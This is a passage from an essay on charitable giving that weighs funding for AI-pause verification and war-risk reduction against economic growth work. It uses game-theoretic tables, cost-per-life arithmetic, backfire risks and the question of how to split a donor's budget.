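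q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 = 2.5, so q ≈ 32%.

When the follower can catch up faster, inspectors have less time to reach that 32%, so they have to look harder and the agreement becomes a greater burden. Neither country will accept a burden greater than its gain from avoiding a race, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Is the agreement worth it? |
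|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 1.50 | Only just |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but neither country would agree to it if monitoring cost twice as much. A verified promise by both countries to do equally good safety research would extend the pause to 25.5 months. These pauses are all much shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed for 2035 to 2040.

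The months themselves deserve little weight. Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the values in the example, and the cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the secrets inspectors might learn. Being overtaken may also matter less than the model assumes. In one simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning passes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced AI first.

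The benefit of a pause depends even more on what happens afterwards. In the simulation, a two-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can somehow end the danger from the other's AI. If the second country carries on, the pause lowers the chance only to 79%. A donor who funds verification should therefore also care about what the two countries would do with the time.

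Still, a donor could aim to make inspections cheaper, which in the model could extend an agreement by a year or more. Engineers can test cheaper methods before any treaty exists. For example, one team could hide a group of chips in a data centre while another tries to find it.

### How much to spend against AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) asks how much a whole country should pay to reduce that risk. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of output per person. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5% of output a year.

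Spending 5% of output a year is worthwhile only if it removes the whole risk. By the same arithmetic, removing a fifth of the risk would be worth 1% of output a year, and removing a fiftieth would be worth 0.1%. Jones says that how much to spend depends on how effective the spending is. In most of the cases his model covers, spending at least 1% of output is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

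He supports this with a comparison to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. At that rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's output, or less than 0.7% a year for two decades, well below the 5% a year that follows from valuing each life at $10 million. But the Covid measures removed only part of the risk, so people may have been willing to pay more for each life they expected to save than this comparison implies.

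For the United States, 1% of output is about $300 billion a year, or 3,000 times the donor's $100 million. Nobody knows how to spend that much well on AI safety. Jones's result is therefore a good reason for governments to spend more and find out what works, but a donor can't use it to estimate how much the next project would achieve.

### The change in risk that would match growth work

To compare one project with another, suppose that $100 million of growth work produces $10 billion in benefits, a return of 100 to one. Suppose also that a great-power war would kill a billion people and that we value each life at $1 million. The deaths would then cost

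1,000,000,000 × $1 million = $1 quadrillion,

and the $100 million would do as much good if it lowered the probability of the war by

$10 billion / $1 quadrillion = 1 in 100,000.

The required change depends on how well the growth work pays and how many people the war would kill.

| Benefits from $100 million of growth work | If the war kills 100 million people | If it kills 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
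| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If we valued each life at $10 million, as Jones does for Americans, each required change would be ten times smaller. But most great-power wars would probably kill far fewer than a billion people. If only one in 20 killed that many and we ignored the deaths in the others, the donor would have to lower the overall chance of war by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. That would reduce the forecasters' 17% chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035 to 16.98%.

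If a grant lowered the chance of a billion-death war by one in 100,000, from 2% to 1.999%, the effect would be impossible to confirm. To detect it with the usual statistical test, researchers would need to watch about three billion histories with the grant and three billion without it. Even if the grant halved the risk to 1%, they would need about 2,300 of each. We have only one history, and decades of peace would be likely whether the grant worked or not.

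A donor can instead break the effect into steps and guess each one. Suppose $100 million has a 5% chance of producing a way to verify AI limits that nobody else would have developed in time. There is then a 2% chance that this makes an agreement possible, and the agreement lowers the risk of the war by half a percentage point. The expected change is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 1 in 200,000,

which is half of what the donor needs. If all three guesses should be twice as high, the answer is one in 25,000 and the grant beats the growth work by a factor of four. If all three should be half as high, it is one in 1.6 million and the growth work wins by a factor of 16. Sensible people could easily disagree by this much.

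Estimates for growth work also come from multiplying guesses, as Pritchett's did for the Indian research institute. But a housing donor can at least see whether a law passed and whether builders then built more homes, though the donor still has to guess how much the grant contributed. This gives a careful donor some reason to discount a war estimate of 100 to one more heavily than a growth estimate of the same size, but not to treat the war estimate as zero.

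### Work that could backfire

The calculation above assumes that the grant can't raise the risk of war. If a grant has a 60% chance of lowering that risk by one in 50,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only one in 250,000.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification research could show people how to evade the rules, and that others could misuse the verification mechanisms. For example, software that reports what a chip is doing could help a government spy on its rivals' companies. Researchers can reduce the risk of evasion by keeping some methods secret, but inspections work best when both sides understand them.

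Safety rules in one country can also make the world less safe. In one of Gan's simulations, a monthly limit on risk makes the leading country's own AI safer but raises the total risk of catastrophe. The limit slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. A donor who campaigns for domestic rules should ask both how much and when those rules would slow companies down.

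Chip restrictions are harder to judge. They anger Beijing and could make talks fail. But in Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so limiting China's chips could also make an agreement last longer. A donor who opposes the restrictions to improve relations might make a treaty easier to sign but less likely to last.

Growth work can also cause harm. A grant that helps biologists make discoveries faster could also lead to the knowledge a terrorist needs sooner, and a donor would find this harm as hard to measure as a change in the risk of war.

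### Projects that serve both aims

Some projects are useful whichever side is right. Faster clinical trials would bring new medicines to patients sooner in ordinary years and vaccines sooner in a pandemic. Better government capacity, another area Coefficient Giving lists, could serve both aims. An agency that can hire good engineers could approve power lines faster and run the incident reporting that Triolo thinks the channel with China needs.

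A donor who helps a science agency choose better projects could also encourage it to spend more on air filters, vaccines and secure software. Even a few years' head start for vaccines could save many lives, though the lead might not last. In a 1955 passage that Clancy quotes, John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation would probably disappear within a decade.

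A project that helps both growth and safety can be worth less than one that helps only one of them. Suppose a clinical trials campaign achieves 60% as much for growth as the best growth project and 30% as much for safety as the best safety project. To a donor who values those two projects equally, the campaign is worth less than either. If it achieved 60% as much on both, it would be the best choice of the three.

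### Whether to divide the money

Uncertainty about which cause is better is, on its own, a weak reason to split money between them, though many donors do so for that reason. Suppose growth work is worth $4 for every dollar spent, while work on AI and war has an even chance of being worth $10 or nothing. The work on AI and war is worth $5 on average, so a donor who wants to do the most good on average should put everything into it.

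The first reason to divide money between the two causes is that the best opportunities in each run out. Suppose that quadrupling the money for either cause doubles the good it does, and that a given sum does twice as much good in AI safety as in growth. If a donor has $100 million and no one else gives, the results are as follows.

| Share to AI safety | Share to growth | Total benefit, in arbitrary units |
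|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 21.2 |
| 80% | 20% | 22.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 20.0 |

The best split is 80% to safety and 20% to growth, although giving everything to safety is only about 11% worse. If other donors are spending $200 million on each cause, the next $100 million should all go to safety, because growth already has more than its ideal share. Splitting money therefore makes most sense for governments and for foundations large enough to fully fund the best projects. A smaller donor should usually fill the largest gap left by others.

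The second reason is that donors can learn. In the example with the uncertain $10, putting $100 million into work on AI and war is worth $500 million on average. If a $5 million trial could show whether the work was useful, the donor could spend the other $95 million on whichever cause turned out better, raising the average to $665 million. A trial could show that an inspection method fails or that neither government will send anyone to the talks, though it couldn't measure the effect on war itself.

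People can't always move money or skills from one cause to another. A donor who gives to the Abundance and Growth Fund because they are concerned about high rents may have no interest in arms control, and a housing economist may be a poor negotiator. A foundation that advises several donors can reasonably support both causes even if its staff think one is better.
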